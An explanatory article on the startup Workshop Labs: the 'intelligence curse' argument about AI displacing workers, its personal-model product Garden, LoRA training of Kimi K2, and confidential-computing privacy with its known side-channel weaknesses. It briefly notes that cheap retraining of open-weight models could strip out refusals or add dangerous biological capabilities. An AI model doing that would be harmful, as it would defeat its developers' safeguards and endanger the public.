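# Workshop Labs: the startup from the authors of "The Intelligence Curse"

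## The company and the argument it was founded on

Workshop Labs was an artificial intelligence company that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded in 2025 to keep people economically useful as AI improves. It planned to give each customer a personal model, an AI model trained further on that person's data, which would work for them and be closed to everyone else, including the company. Drago, the chief executive, had studied history and politics at Oxford and managed local election campaigns in North Carolina. According to his profile at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, he then led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety. Laine, the chief technology officer, had done AI safety research, some of it at MATS. In April 2026 the company joined Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, where both founders now work.

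A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Post-training is further training of an existing model to change how it behaves or to add knowledge. The plan depended on open-weight models and post-training because together they let a startup take a large model that somebody else had paid to build and adapt it to one person.

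### The intelligence curse

The company grew out of an argument about incentives. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and large firms look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools and honest courts, since those raise what its citizens earn. A software firm that cannot find enough programmers offers them high salaries and perks such as laundry service. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what they expect once AI can do the work instead, which is that those in power will lose their incentive to invest in people.

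"The Intelligence Curse" takes its name from the "resource curse", economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with mixed economies. A state that lives on oil revenue needs wells, roads to the port and some people to run them, but a better-educated public adds little to its income. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching tax receipts for the same pattern. The curse would be taking hold if rich countries' budgets came to depend on taxing AI companies as Norway's and Saudi Arabia's depend on oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

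Outcomes in oil states vary, though. The essays cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on the public when they fear losing power. Norway avoided the resource curse differently, because it already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil.

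So the resource alone does not determine the outcome. Drago and Laine accept this, but they think AI leaves fewer ways to escape the curse. An autocrat with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones has less to fear from a crowd than Oman's sultan had. Oil's owners also have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, whereas AI does not. No historical case supports these forecasts. The analogy is a good argument that the pressure will exist but a weaker one that societies will give in to it, and Drago and Laine acknowledge in the essays that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia.

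Drago and Laine also describe how people would lose their jobs, in a process they call "pyramid replacement". A large white-collar firm is shaped like a pyramid. It hires many graduates every year because some rise, others leave, and somebody has to do the simple tasks. If an AI system could do a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, most firms would hire fewer juniors, and later none, rather than sack everybody at once. A recession or a bad quarter would then prompt them to lay off the bottom layers. Better systems would take over most of the remaining roles until only the top executives were left. In the final stage, which Drago and Laine consider the most speculative, the boards of a few firms would replace the executives too. Competition drives the process, since a firm that keeps its staff loses ground to one that doesn't. Regulation, unions and cautious managers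 could slow it down.

The sequence applies to office work. In an interview with Gus Docker, Drago guessed that manual work would be automated later and more suddenly, once capable robots exist. The interview ran first as the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) and then as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*.

By late 2026 the premise about capability had strong support. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A freelance project comes with a brief that an outsider can follow, so the index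 is weaker evidence about work that depends on knowing a particular office and its people.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of the young had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the opening stage of pyramid replacement, when firms stop hiring before they fire anyone. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*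 (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, which points to other causes. None of the three studies found the mass layoffs of the later stages.

Drago and Laine worry most about the loss of bargaining power that would follow. Work is most people's main way to influence the world. Talent is currently hard to buy, and investors pay enormous sums to back a few founders because they can't get the same results by spending the money themselves. AI that replaces labour would remove this difficulty, since anyone with enough computing power could run another copy of an AI star researcher. Wealthy people could then buy results directly, and people who start without wealth would have few ways to improve their position.

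Docker asked Drago why a universal basic income couldn't protect everybody, since societies already protect pensioners, who produce little. Drago answered that pensioners spent forty years paying in, and that workers won those protections while they still had something to bargain with. He said people who never worked would depend on the next election. His answer is fair about how pensions arose, but it gives little weight to voting. The essays list votes as a source of leverage, and people without jobs would still have them. Docker also asked who would buy anything if nobody earned a wage. Drago said companies would sell to one another, mostly land, energy and computing, in an economy with fewer cafés and more data centres.

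### The remedy, and the part the company took on

In the essays, Drago and Laine propose to avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means protecting the world against AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. They want this for its own sake and because a catastrophe, or the fear of one, would give governments a reason to restrict control of AI to very few people. Diffusing means giving ordinary people AI that makes them better at their work. Democratising means tying institutions more closely to citizens, through measures such as campaign finance reform and faster courts, so that governments keep serving the public when they no longer need its labour.

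Workshop Labs took on one part of diffusion. The essays list technologies to build, from augmented reality to home-owned computing power. The list includes easy post-training, so that people and small firms can build their own knowledge and taste into models, and tools that let people keep control of their data. Drago said in the interview that he and Laine had more or less stumbled into starting a company. They had been publishing on the problem, realised they had to propose something technical, and wanted to build part of it themselves.

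They expected diffusion to work in two stages. In the near term, better tools would lengthen the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone. Later, when few people could compete with AI at the work itself, each person would own an agent closely fitted to their judgement, and its earnings would be their taxable income. They acknowledge in the essays that augmenting people is not a permanent fix, but the delay would give voters time to notice what is happening and let ownership of the AI economy spread.

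The length of the delay is hard to estimate. Drago and Laine expected at least a few years. They cited measurements by the evaluation group METR. If METR's trend continued, AI would need almost seven more years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, though they thought breakthroughs would probably shorten that. The Remote Labor Index measures something different, but its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months makes a slow schedule harder to believe.

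### The bet on tacit knowledge

In early April 2025, before there was any product, Drago and Laine (2025) set out the company's founding idea in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*. They took it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals. Their example is a person who keeps hearing neighbours wish for a coffee shop on their street, a demand that a very clever corporation could miss. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing a job and it is hard to write down, so public training data mostly lacks it. They added that language models tend towards a bland average of what is online. They announced a plan to tune models to individuals and train them on what those individuals know.

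The bet can be laid out as a chain:

1. A worker's tacit knowledge is scarce.
2. A model trained on it makes the worker more productive.
3. The worker alone controls that model.
4. Employers and customers therefore go on needing the worker.

Workshop Labs compressed this into the slogan for its Garden product, "AI that makes you irreplaceable".

Drago's evidence for scarcity was the behaviour of the AI companies. He told Docker that they were pushing into people's browsers and paying experts to help build training exercises because progress now depended on data about how people actually do things. His example of the productivity gain was Nomads & Vagabonds, the artist who made the artwork for the essays. The artist trains an image model on his own work, generates hundreds of pictures and releases a handful. Drago could not get comparable results from the same kind of model. This is a good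 example, but it is a single case from a trade where customers pay for a recognisable personal style, which an insurance claims handler's employer may not want.

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, go after the scarcity itself. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, for instance a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each shop is worth little without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. As long as that knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the firm produces most when the manager owns the shop. She then has something to fall back on if talks with the chain break down, and so has more reason to learn what the neighbours like. AI turns such know-how into data that headquarters can hold. Once that happens, the gains from coordination can decide the matter. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction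 multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of her ordinary return that she could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is then more efficient whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could realise a fifth of her return alone, the threshold is 1.6, so a coordination gain above 60% is enough. If headquarters can handle only K of its N branches at once, the threshold becomes (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)), which falls as AI raises K.

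Their evidence that this happens comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain ran a central system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart later moved stocking decisions from its stores to headquarters. These cases show that firms centralise when they can, but not how much of a skilled person's judgement AI will capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data and in work that requires seeing and handling things on site, and that the law may reserve some decisions for humans. They expect the purely technical exceptions to shrink. They also note the opposite possibility, that headquarters' own knowledge becomes portable, so a local business can use it and needs headquarters less.

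Their argument is awkward for personal models in particular. Training one converts a person's know-how into weights, a file that somebody can copy. Workshop Labs was therefore doing the codifying that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. Hayek could assume that knowledge stays with its owner, but the company had to rely on technical safeguards to keep it there.

Drago said that someone who gives a lab everything about their working life for slightly better answers is one button push away from having that data sold and used to automate them. Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated social purpose, which Drago described as not automating people. He did not ask customers to rely on that purpose, though. The main safeguard was to be a technical system called Silo, meant to train and run models on data that the company itself could not read.

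Locking the model doesn't protect copies of a person's knowledge that are stored elsewhere. An employee's emails, documents and recorded calls sit largely on the employer's systems, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite work in which AI learned the habits of skilled staff from transcripts of this kind. Docker said that managers will want to train AI on what their workers know, while workers will want to withhold it. Drago replied that half of Americans work at small and medium-sized businesses, where most people do something that nobody else there does. That is a good answer for a freelancer or the owner of a small firm, who controls the records as well as the know-how, but it doesn't address the large companies where pyramid replacement is supposed to begin.

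The lock also does not prevent people from selling what they know. Docker imagined a lab offering a poorly paid mathematics student hundreds of dollars for each worked proof. Drago thought labs would not pay everyone on earth a few hundred dollars. He also thought a private tool would win only by being better than the alternatives, with privacy as a second attraction, much as people buy Apple's devices. But a lab does not need to pay everyone, because if enough people in one trade sell their knowledge, the knowledge of those who refused is no longer scarce.

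When a general model can do the job adequately at a low price, a rational employer keeps the worker only if the extra output from the worker and the personal model together is worth more than the worker's wage. That condition gets harder to meet each year, because general models keep improving and getting cheaper while workers still need enough to live on. In Drago and Laine's own account of pyramid replacement, AI agents eventually do the work better when junior employees stop interrupting them.

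Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) argues for moving from the big AI providers to open-weight models that people run on their own machines, partly for the control this gives and partly to spread out the demand for electricity. He doubts that this alone would save anyone's job, because he suspects many companies would accept an AI worker that was less reliable than a person if it was fast and cheap enough. He proposes a "Colin model" that reflects his voice, tastes and preferences, and that others can use only by working with him. He notes in a footnote that Workshop Labs has roughly this mission, and adds that such models must be impossible to steal.

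Raffel's version shows what the bet depends on. Exclusive access raises a person's value only where a buyer wants what that person in particular would produce. A client may want a certain architect's judgement, but a buyer of routine work wants the task done, and a model that is merely exclusive adds nothing. Control also depends on a supply of good open-weight models, and Raffel worries that the rich companies that release them, many of them Chinese, may stop as costs rise. Drago likewise called cheap, widely available AI necessary but not sufficient for breaking the curse.

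People with little scarce knowledge benefit least from this approach. Drago and Laine concede that augmentation may raise the returns to talent and widen the gap between the top and everyone else. They argue that states would still invest in education to find the outliers, even if only a small fraction of people remained economically relevant, and they call for redistribution and a culture of noblesse oblige to deal with the rest. This is little comfort from a programme meant to keep ordinary people in the economy, especially for new graduates, who have had no time to build up tacit knowledge and whom pyramid replacement hits first. Drago's advice to them on The Cognitive Revolution had little to do with personal models. He said the consulting jobs were going away even if his company achieved all its goals, and that young people should take risks now and find work that nobody else at their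 company does.

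## Training a model on one person's data

Workshop Labs tried to build the personal model with a product called Garden, which it described in late 2025 as three steps named Plant, Grow and Use. A user added their data, and a model learned their voice, style and areas of knowledge. The model then brought up whatever the user ought to be thinking about. New emails, documents and calendar events would keep updating it, so the user only had to set it up once.

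According to Workshop Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025), Garden could read whichever of Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar a user connected. It trained a separate model for each user, on that user's data alone. It could also draft emails and create documents, but it sent nothing until the user told it to. The policy also lists Anthropic's Claude, a general model, as the service Garden used for inference (generating answers). So Garden was then at least partly a general model with access to personal data, and it is unclear how much of an answer came from the user's own model.

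Garden got as far as a closed beta with a waitlist. In its engineering posts, the company explains how to train a very large model cheaply, but not how to fit one to a particular user, including how to turn an inbox into training examples or check that the result resembles its owner.

A simpler way to make a model personal is retrieval, which lets the model look things up in the person's data. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a man asking about his minivan. Gemini finds the photo of his licence plate and the relevant emails and answers from them, but Google does not train the model directly on his inbox or photo library. An advantage of retrieval is that the model can use a new email as soon as it arrives and can no longer use one that has been deleted.

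The case for training is that much of what a person knows isn't in any single document. A lawyer's sense of when to settle might show up only as a pattern across thousands of messages, and a search returns only a handful. Training can draw on the whole history, however long it is. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) cites earlier findings that training helps more as a user's history gets longer and that it adds to the benefit of retrieval, so a sensible product would probably do both.

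### How LoRA makes one model per person affordable

A language model consists mostly of matrices, large grids of numbers by which it multiplies its input. Ordinary post-training, or full fine-tuning, can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it contains 49 million numbers. B has 7,000 rows but only a few columns. The number of columns in B is called the rank, and A has that many rows and 7,000 columns. At rank 16, B and A contain 112,000 numbers each, so training adjusts 224,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many as W contains. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly it changes W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

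B and A make up an adapter. Because W never changes, a company can load the base model once, keep many customers' adapters in memory beside it, and apply the right one to each request. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes inference software that already does this. LoRA also needs fewer chips for training. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight it might change, and Thinking Machines estimates that it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running the model.

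Thinking Machines also found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when there was more data than the adapter could hold. One person's emails and documents are a small dataset by these standards, so LoRA was a reasonable choice for Workshop Labs.

Even with adapters, each customer needs a separate training run, which *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) identifies as the obstacle to scaling. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained with, so a company that moves to a better base model has to retrain every customer's adapter.

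### The attempt with Hugging Face's software

Workshop Labs wanted to do this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and one of the largest open-weight models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that nearly every layer contains many small networks called experts, 384 in this case, and a router picks eight of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model therefore uses only about 32 billion of its parameters at a time.

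The experts hold almost all of the model's parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card for a later model in the family, lists 60 layers of experts, each expert converting between vectors of 7,168 and 2,048 numbers. An expert of this type has three matrices, so the total comes to about a trillion parameters. At rank 16 on every expert, one customer's adapter would have about 10 billion numbers and take up about 20 GB, which is still far less than a private copy of the model.

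In a post called *Open Weights isn't Open Training*, Workshop Labs described trying to train Kimi K2 Thinking with the free software libraries of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. The weights take up only 594 GB because Moonshot prepared the model to store most of its parameters in four bits each. The team's machine had eight Nvidia H200 chips with a total of 1,128 GB of memory, which left 534 GB for everything that training adds. This is tight, given that vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* guide recommends the same eight chips just for running the model.

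The test was to make the model talk like Yoda, the Star Wars character who inverts his sentences. It is a good first test because anyone can easily see whether training has changed anything. But it tests style, so a model could pass without having learned any facts about its user.

After working through a series of faults in the libraries, the team got a run to process 364 tokens a second. The run still left the expert layers untrained, and it cost 6 to 9 times as much per token as Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a paid post-training service that had offered Kimi K2 Thinking since December 2025.

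That last problem was probably worse than the price, because the Hugging Face run skipped the layers where training seems to help most. Thinking Machines compared adapters on different parts of a model and found that they did clearly worse when they left out the layers that contain the experts. In an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 250 million numbers on the attention layers, which relate words to one another, did worse than one with 240 million on the other layers. The same pattern appeared in a mixture-of-experts model. Adding attention layers to an adapter that already covered the rest brought no further gain.

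### Trellis

The team then wrote its own software, Trellis. One of its members, addiefoote8, wrote on the forum Hacker News in March 2026 that they had started from PrimeRL, an open-source training system, added support for Kimi and checked the results against Moonshot's own service. The first version handled 125 tokens a second, slower than the Hugging Face run. The final one handled 6,660 on a single machine with eight H200s.

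Part of the gain came from changing how the chips share the model. The first version used fully sharded training, in which each of the eight chips stores an eighth of every layer. When the computation reaches a layer, each chip fetches the missing parts from the other seven, processes its share of the text and discards what it fetched. For this mixture-of-experts model, that means moving about 17 billion parameters at every expert layer, although each token uses only 8 of the 384 experts.

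Trellis switched to expert parallelism, which leaves the experts where they are. Each of the eight chips keeps 48 of a layer's 384 experts, and tokens are sent to the chips that hold the experts they need. Each token at that point is a list of 7,168 numbers, which is little data to send. Fireworks AI, another company that trains open-weight models, points out that this method requires an exchange between all the chips at every expert layer. It adds that the load is hard to balance when the experts don't divide evenly among the chips, though in Trellis they do. According to addiefoote8, many further optimisations followed this first step.

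Workshop Labs advertised the result as "50x faster", which is correct relative to the team's own first version (6,660 tokens a second against 125), though nobody would have chosen to use that version. The Hugging Face run, at 364 tokens a second, is closer to what an outsider could have achieved with existing tools, and Trellis was about 18 times faster than that. But the Hugging Face run trained less of the model and would presumably have been slower with the experts included, so the true improvement over the free alternatives was probably more than 18-fold, though there is no measurement of how much more.

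The team also said that Trellis was, per token, "cheaper than anything on the market, including training APIs like Tinker". The company's other figures make this believable. If the Hugging Face run cost 6 to 9 times Tinker's price, an 18-fold speed-up on the same chips brings the cost down to between a third and a half of Tinker's price. This holds only if the chips are always busy, because somebody who rents eight H200s also pays for idle hours, while a Tinker customer pays only for the tokens used.

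Training speed determines whether regular updates to a personal model are practical. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a communication aid that its author built for their own use. Training on the author's own conversations took about 22.4 million tokens. Trellis would need 56 minutes for that many, compared with 17 hours for the Hugging Face run and about two days for the first version of Trellis. An hour on an expensive machine is affordable for a monthly update, though perhaps not for a daily one.

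Workshop Labs planned to release the code within one or two weeks of the announcement, after a safety check. Drago said in the Hacker News thread that the team wanted to know whether much faster training on a small number of chips would "seriously democratize dangerous bio capabilities". The worry is that anyone who can retrain a large open-weight model can also teach it things its developer left out, or train away its refusals. Drago expected the answer to be no. Others on the team looked forward to researchers being able to train and inspect a frontier model, since small models lack much of the behaviour worth studying. Workshop Labs appears to have published neither the code nor the result of the check.

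Any technical lead Trellis gave Workshop Labs was short, because others have since filled much of the gap. Prime Intellect reports using its PrimeRL software to train GLM-5, another very large mixture-of-experts model, on 28 machines with H200 chips. This was reinforcement learning on long software tasks, a much heavier job than the one Trellis did on a single machine. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The same day, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced open-source software for running and training it.

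### How well personal models work

Fast training is useful only if a model trained on one person's data does that person's work better than a general model. Research so far is mixed on whether it does.

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *From Retrieval to Weights*. They used the Google search histories of 150 people to collect the text of pages each person had visited, then trained one adapter per person for a very small open-weight model. On pages from the same person's history that were not used in training, the adapter raised the log-probability of the text by 0.380 nats per token over the base model, which corresponds to giving each token about 46% more probability. On other people's pages, the improvement was 0.107 nats smaller. So nearly three quarters of the gain was general, and the rest was specific to the person.

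Wigbels and colleagues also used 36 general-knowledge questions that the participants had answered to test whether each adapter had captured what its owner knew. An adapter that had done so should have picked the same answers as its owner, including the wrong ones. After a correction for the model's preference for stock phrases, the adapters matched their owners' answers no more often than the base model did. They made the right answer more probable when their owners had chosen it, but made their owners' particular mistakes less probable.

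A Garden customer might be happy with that, as few people want their errors copied. But it suggests that the adapters mostly picked up facts from web pages, which a larger general model would already have known. The study is a limited guide to Garden because its base model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the pages a person reads are a poorer record of their judgement than the emails they write.

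In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examine how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They trained a separate adapter for each user and looked for directions of change that the adapters shared. They found that 32 shared directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for between 54% and 68% of the changes in the adapters of held-out users, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

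They then built a system that learns a set of shared components from many users and gives each new user only eight numbers. The private adapters they compared it with had 4.19 million numbers each. On six tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark that includes classification, predicting ratings and writing short texts, the system did better on all 12 measures. It also kept an advantage when users had little history.

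This is a problem for Garden's design, because the shared components have to be trained on somebody's data and Workshop Labs promised in its privacy policy that there would be "no data pooling or cross-user learning". The company could have used public datasets or data from volunteers, but it could not have improved the components with its customers' data, as a less scrupulous competitor could. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* describes a similar approach, in which a model first learns a task from many users' data on a server and then learns about an individual from that person's records alone.

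However, LaMP is a weak test of the bet on tacit knowledge because it consists of ratings and short texts. Eight numbers can record that a reviewer tends to give low ratings, but not what an account manager knows about forty clients. If that kind of knowledge is what makes people valuable, a full adapter may still be worth having, and LaMP would not show it.

*PLUME* (2026) reports that separate adapters often overfit, memorising a small history instead of learning the pattern behind it. It also reports that their performance is unstable because users differ so much in the amount and quality of their writing. Together with the finding that training helps more as the history gets longer, this implies that personal models work best for people with long careers on record.

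*I, Robot?* judged models mainly by whether their output felt representative of its author's style and background, because accuracy proved insufficient as a measure. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini did well by that standard, while Gemma became noticeably less coherent after training. This is a sensible way to choose a communication aid, but an employer deciding whether to keep somebody on would want to know how good the work is.

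None of these studies measured whether a personal model makes its owner more productive or better paid, and Workshop Labs published no such figures for Garden. A useful experiment would have people do their real jobs for some weeks with a personal model and for some weeks with a strong general model that can search the same files. Google already offers roughly the second setup, so people have no reason to pay for training a personal model unless it works better.

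## Keeping customers' data hidden from the company itself

Workshop Labs' economic argument depended on privacy, because anyone who could read a customer's data or copy the trained model's weights could build that person's replacement. The company promised personal AI "in complete privacy" on its Garden page. It wanted hardware to enforce that promise, because a new owner or a board short of money can rewrite a privacy policy.

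Most online services encrypt data in transit and in storage, but not while it is in use. A computer can't train a model on encrypted text, so an ordinary server decrypts the text in memory first. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who could then read it: the software that manages the machine, another tenant, or someone with physical access. The provider usually holds the keys to the stored files as well, so it can open them. Customers could avoid this by running the model at home, but few people own the eight data-centre chips that Kimi K2 Thinking needs.

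### One training job through Silo

Workshop Labs described its solution, Silo, in a post in early 2026. Silo ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and detects attempts to tamper with it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the same protection to GPUs, the chips that do the training.

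A job began when the customer's device sent a request and the encrypted data to a TEE that spanned a processor and several GPUs. Silo decrypted the data only inside the TEE and trained the model on it. It then encrypted the new weights with the customer's key and stored the file outside the TEE. Tinfoil (2026), the company that supplied the TEEs, wrote that the weights "never leave", which is true only of the unencrypted weights.

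When the customer wanted to use the model, Silo brought the file back into a TEE and decrypted it beside the base model. Because customers' models differed only in their adapters, one cluster could serve many customers. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second over the encrypted link from the processor to one GPU, on newer chips than Workshop Labs used for Trellis. At that speed, loading a 20 GB adapter to switch customers would take about two seconds, or less if each GPU fetched a part.

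The drawback of sharing a cluster is that Silo's own code would have had to keep customers separate from each other. The hardware keeps the operator out of a TEE, but it doesn't separate two customers whose models run inside the same one.

Tinfoil is a start-up that pitched itself on the website of the investor Y Combinator as hosting AI models with "zero data access and retention". Its product, Tinfoil Containers, runs a packaged program in a TEE with up to eight GPUs and gives the operator no remote login. Workshop Labs built the login system, the multi-GPU training jobs and the software that served the models, all of which ran inside the containers. Laine said Tinfoil Containers made the friction of deploying to TEEs "almost nonexistent".

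Workshop Labs could hardly have used a large cloud provider instead. According to Tinfoil, Microsoft and Google were the only large providers offering TEEs with GPUs in March 2026, and both limited customers to a single H100 chip. Kimi K2 Thinking's weights take up 594 GB, far more than one H100 can hold.

### How a customer could check

A TEE is little use if the company can quietly run different software in it. Remote attestation lets the customer's device find out what is running before it sends any data:

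1. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPUs produce a signed report of their own.
2. The customer's device checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a public log, in which every release of the software leaves a record.
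3. The device ties its encrypted connection to the machine that produced the report. Without this step, an operator could show the report from an honest machine and send the data to another one.

Tinfoil's software won't connect if a check fails. Workshop Labs could still have released a version of Silo that copied customers' data, but doing so would have left a public record of the release.

### What the protection costs

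Confidential mode slows a job down because data and commands moving between the processor and the GPUs must be encrypted and pass through an extra staging area. Calculations inside a GPU run about as fast as in normal mode.

Workshop Labs measured how much confidential mode slows training by using identical hardware with the mode on and off. It did one warm-up run and five short runs, then extrapolated that confidential mode would add 11 minutes, or about 9%, to a two-hour job. Changing only the mode is the right way to isolate its effect, but five short runs are not many, and tests with other models have since found slowdowns from slightly worse to about five times worse.

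Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report Tinfoil's own tests, which found that training lost between 18% and 32% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the firm Confidential.ai, found a smaller slowdown. Applied to a two-hour job, the results compare as follows:

| Test | What it trained | Chips | Extra time |
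|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs | A Silo job | Identical machines, mode on and off | 11 minutes |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 | 13 minutes |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-parameter ordinary model | 8 B200 | 16 minutes |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200 | 26 minutes |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 57 minutes |
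| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300 | 32 minutes |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 51 minutes |

The slowdown is greatest for LoRA. Verma and Drean explain that each step of a LoRA run needs much the same command traffic as a step of full fine-tuning but involves less computation, so the delay takes up a larger share of the time. Tinfoil sells confidential computing and has no reason to exaggerate the slowdown, which makes these figures fairly believable.

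It is unclear why Silo did so much better. Kimi K2 Thinking uses roughly as many parameters for each token as Gemma 4 31B, so computation per token doesn't explain the gap. Training code written for confidential mode, or larger batches of text, might explain it. An hour's training would take about 65 minutes on Workshop Labs' figure and just under 90 on Tinfoil's worst one, and a customer who updates a model monthly could accept either.

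The slowdown from confidential mode is harder to estimate for answering questions, because it depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of throughput at 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. NVIDIA reports losses of 1% to 7.5% on its own chips. But when Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with the popular program vLLM, confidential mode more than doubled the wait between tokens for a single request. With 32 longer requests at once, it increased the wait by 49%. A young service with few customers would see a slowdown nearer the high end.

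### What customers still had to trust

Silo reduced the number of parties a customer had to trust, but several remained. Trust in the makers of the processors and GPUs was the most basic requirement, since every attestation depends on their keys and designs. Customers also had to trust the low-level software that starts the machine. In October 2026 Tinfoil announced that it had replaced about a million lines of this firmware with 300 lines of assembly code, which suggests how much code earlier customers had to trust.

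GitHub's build system was another. It turned the source code into the program that ran in the TEE, so an attacker who got into the build could have added a back door before anyone took the fingerprint. The log would then have listed the tampered program, and every customer's check would have passed. Attacks on build systems are common. *Supply Chain Security* (Dai, 2026) counts five high-profile software supply-chain compromises in two months, including one that affected the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager.

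Customers also needed somebody to read the code. A matching fingerprint proves that a machine is running the program in the log, but that program could still expose customers' data, by accident or on purpose. Tinfoil's checks work even when a company keeps its code private, as Workshop Labs apparently did with Trellis. An independent audit would have checked the code for such problems, but none had taken place when Workshop Labs published its post on Silo. The company joined Thinking Machines Lab soon afterwards and appears never to have published an audit. Tinfoil's list of posts, which runs to November 2026, doesn't include one either. The claim that Workshop Labs could not read its customers' data therefore rests on a sound design and the company's word that it implemented it correctly.

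Silo also protected only the data that stayed inside it, and whatever Garden sent to Claude for answers went to another company's servers.

### Attacks on the hardware

A TEE can leak information even if nobody breaks its encryption. A host that can't read a program's memory may still see which parts the program uses and when, and can sometimes work out the contents from that pattern. Security researchers call such leaks side channels. Workshop Labs replied that attacks using them need many repetitions.

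That is true of many side-channel attacks, but Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed an exception in *TDXRay*, published in May 2026. They studied Intel's TEE technology, one of the two kinds that Tinfoil uses. Acting as a malicious host, they monitored memory use while a language model's software split a user's prompt into tokens. They reported that they could reliably recover the prompt from a single recording. Silo would have had to split a customer's emails into tokens before training on them, so a similar attack might have exposed those too, though the researchers tested only prompts. They describe a way for software to disguise its memory use as a short-term remedy, but think Intel needs to improve the technology itself.

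Tinfoil's other kind of TEE comes from AMD. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

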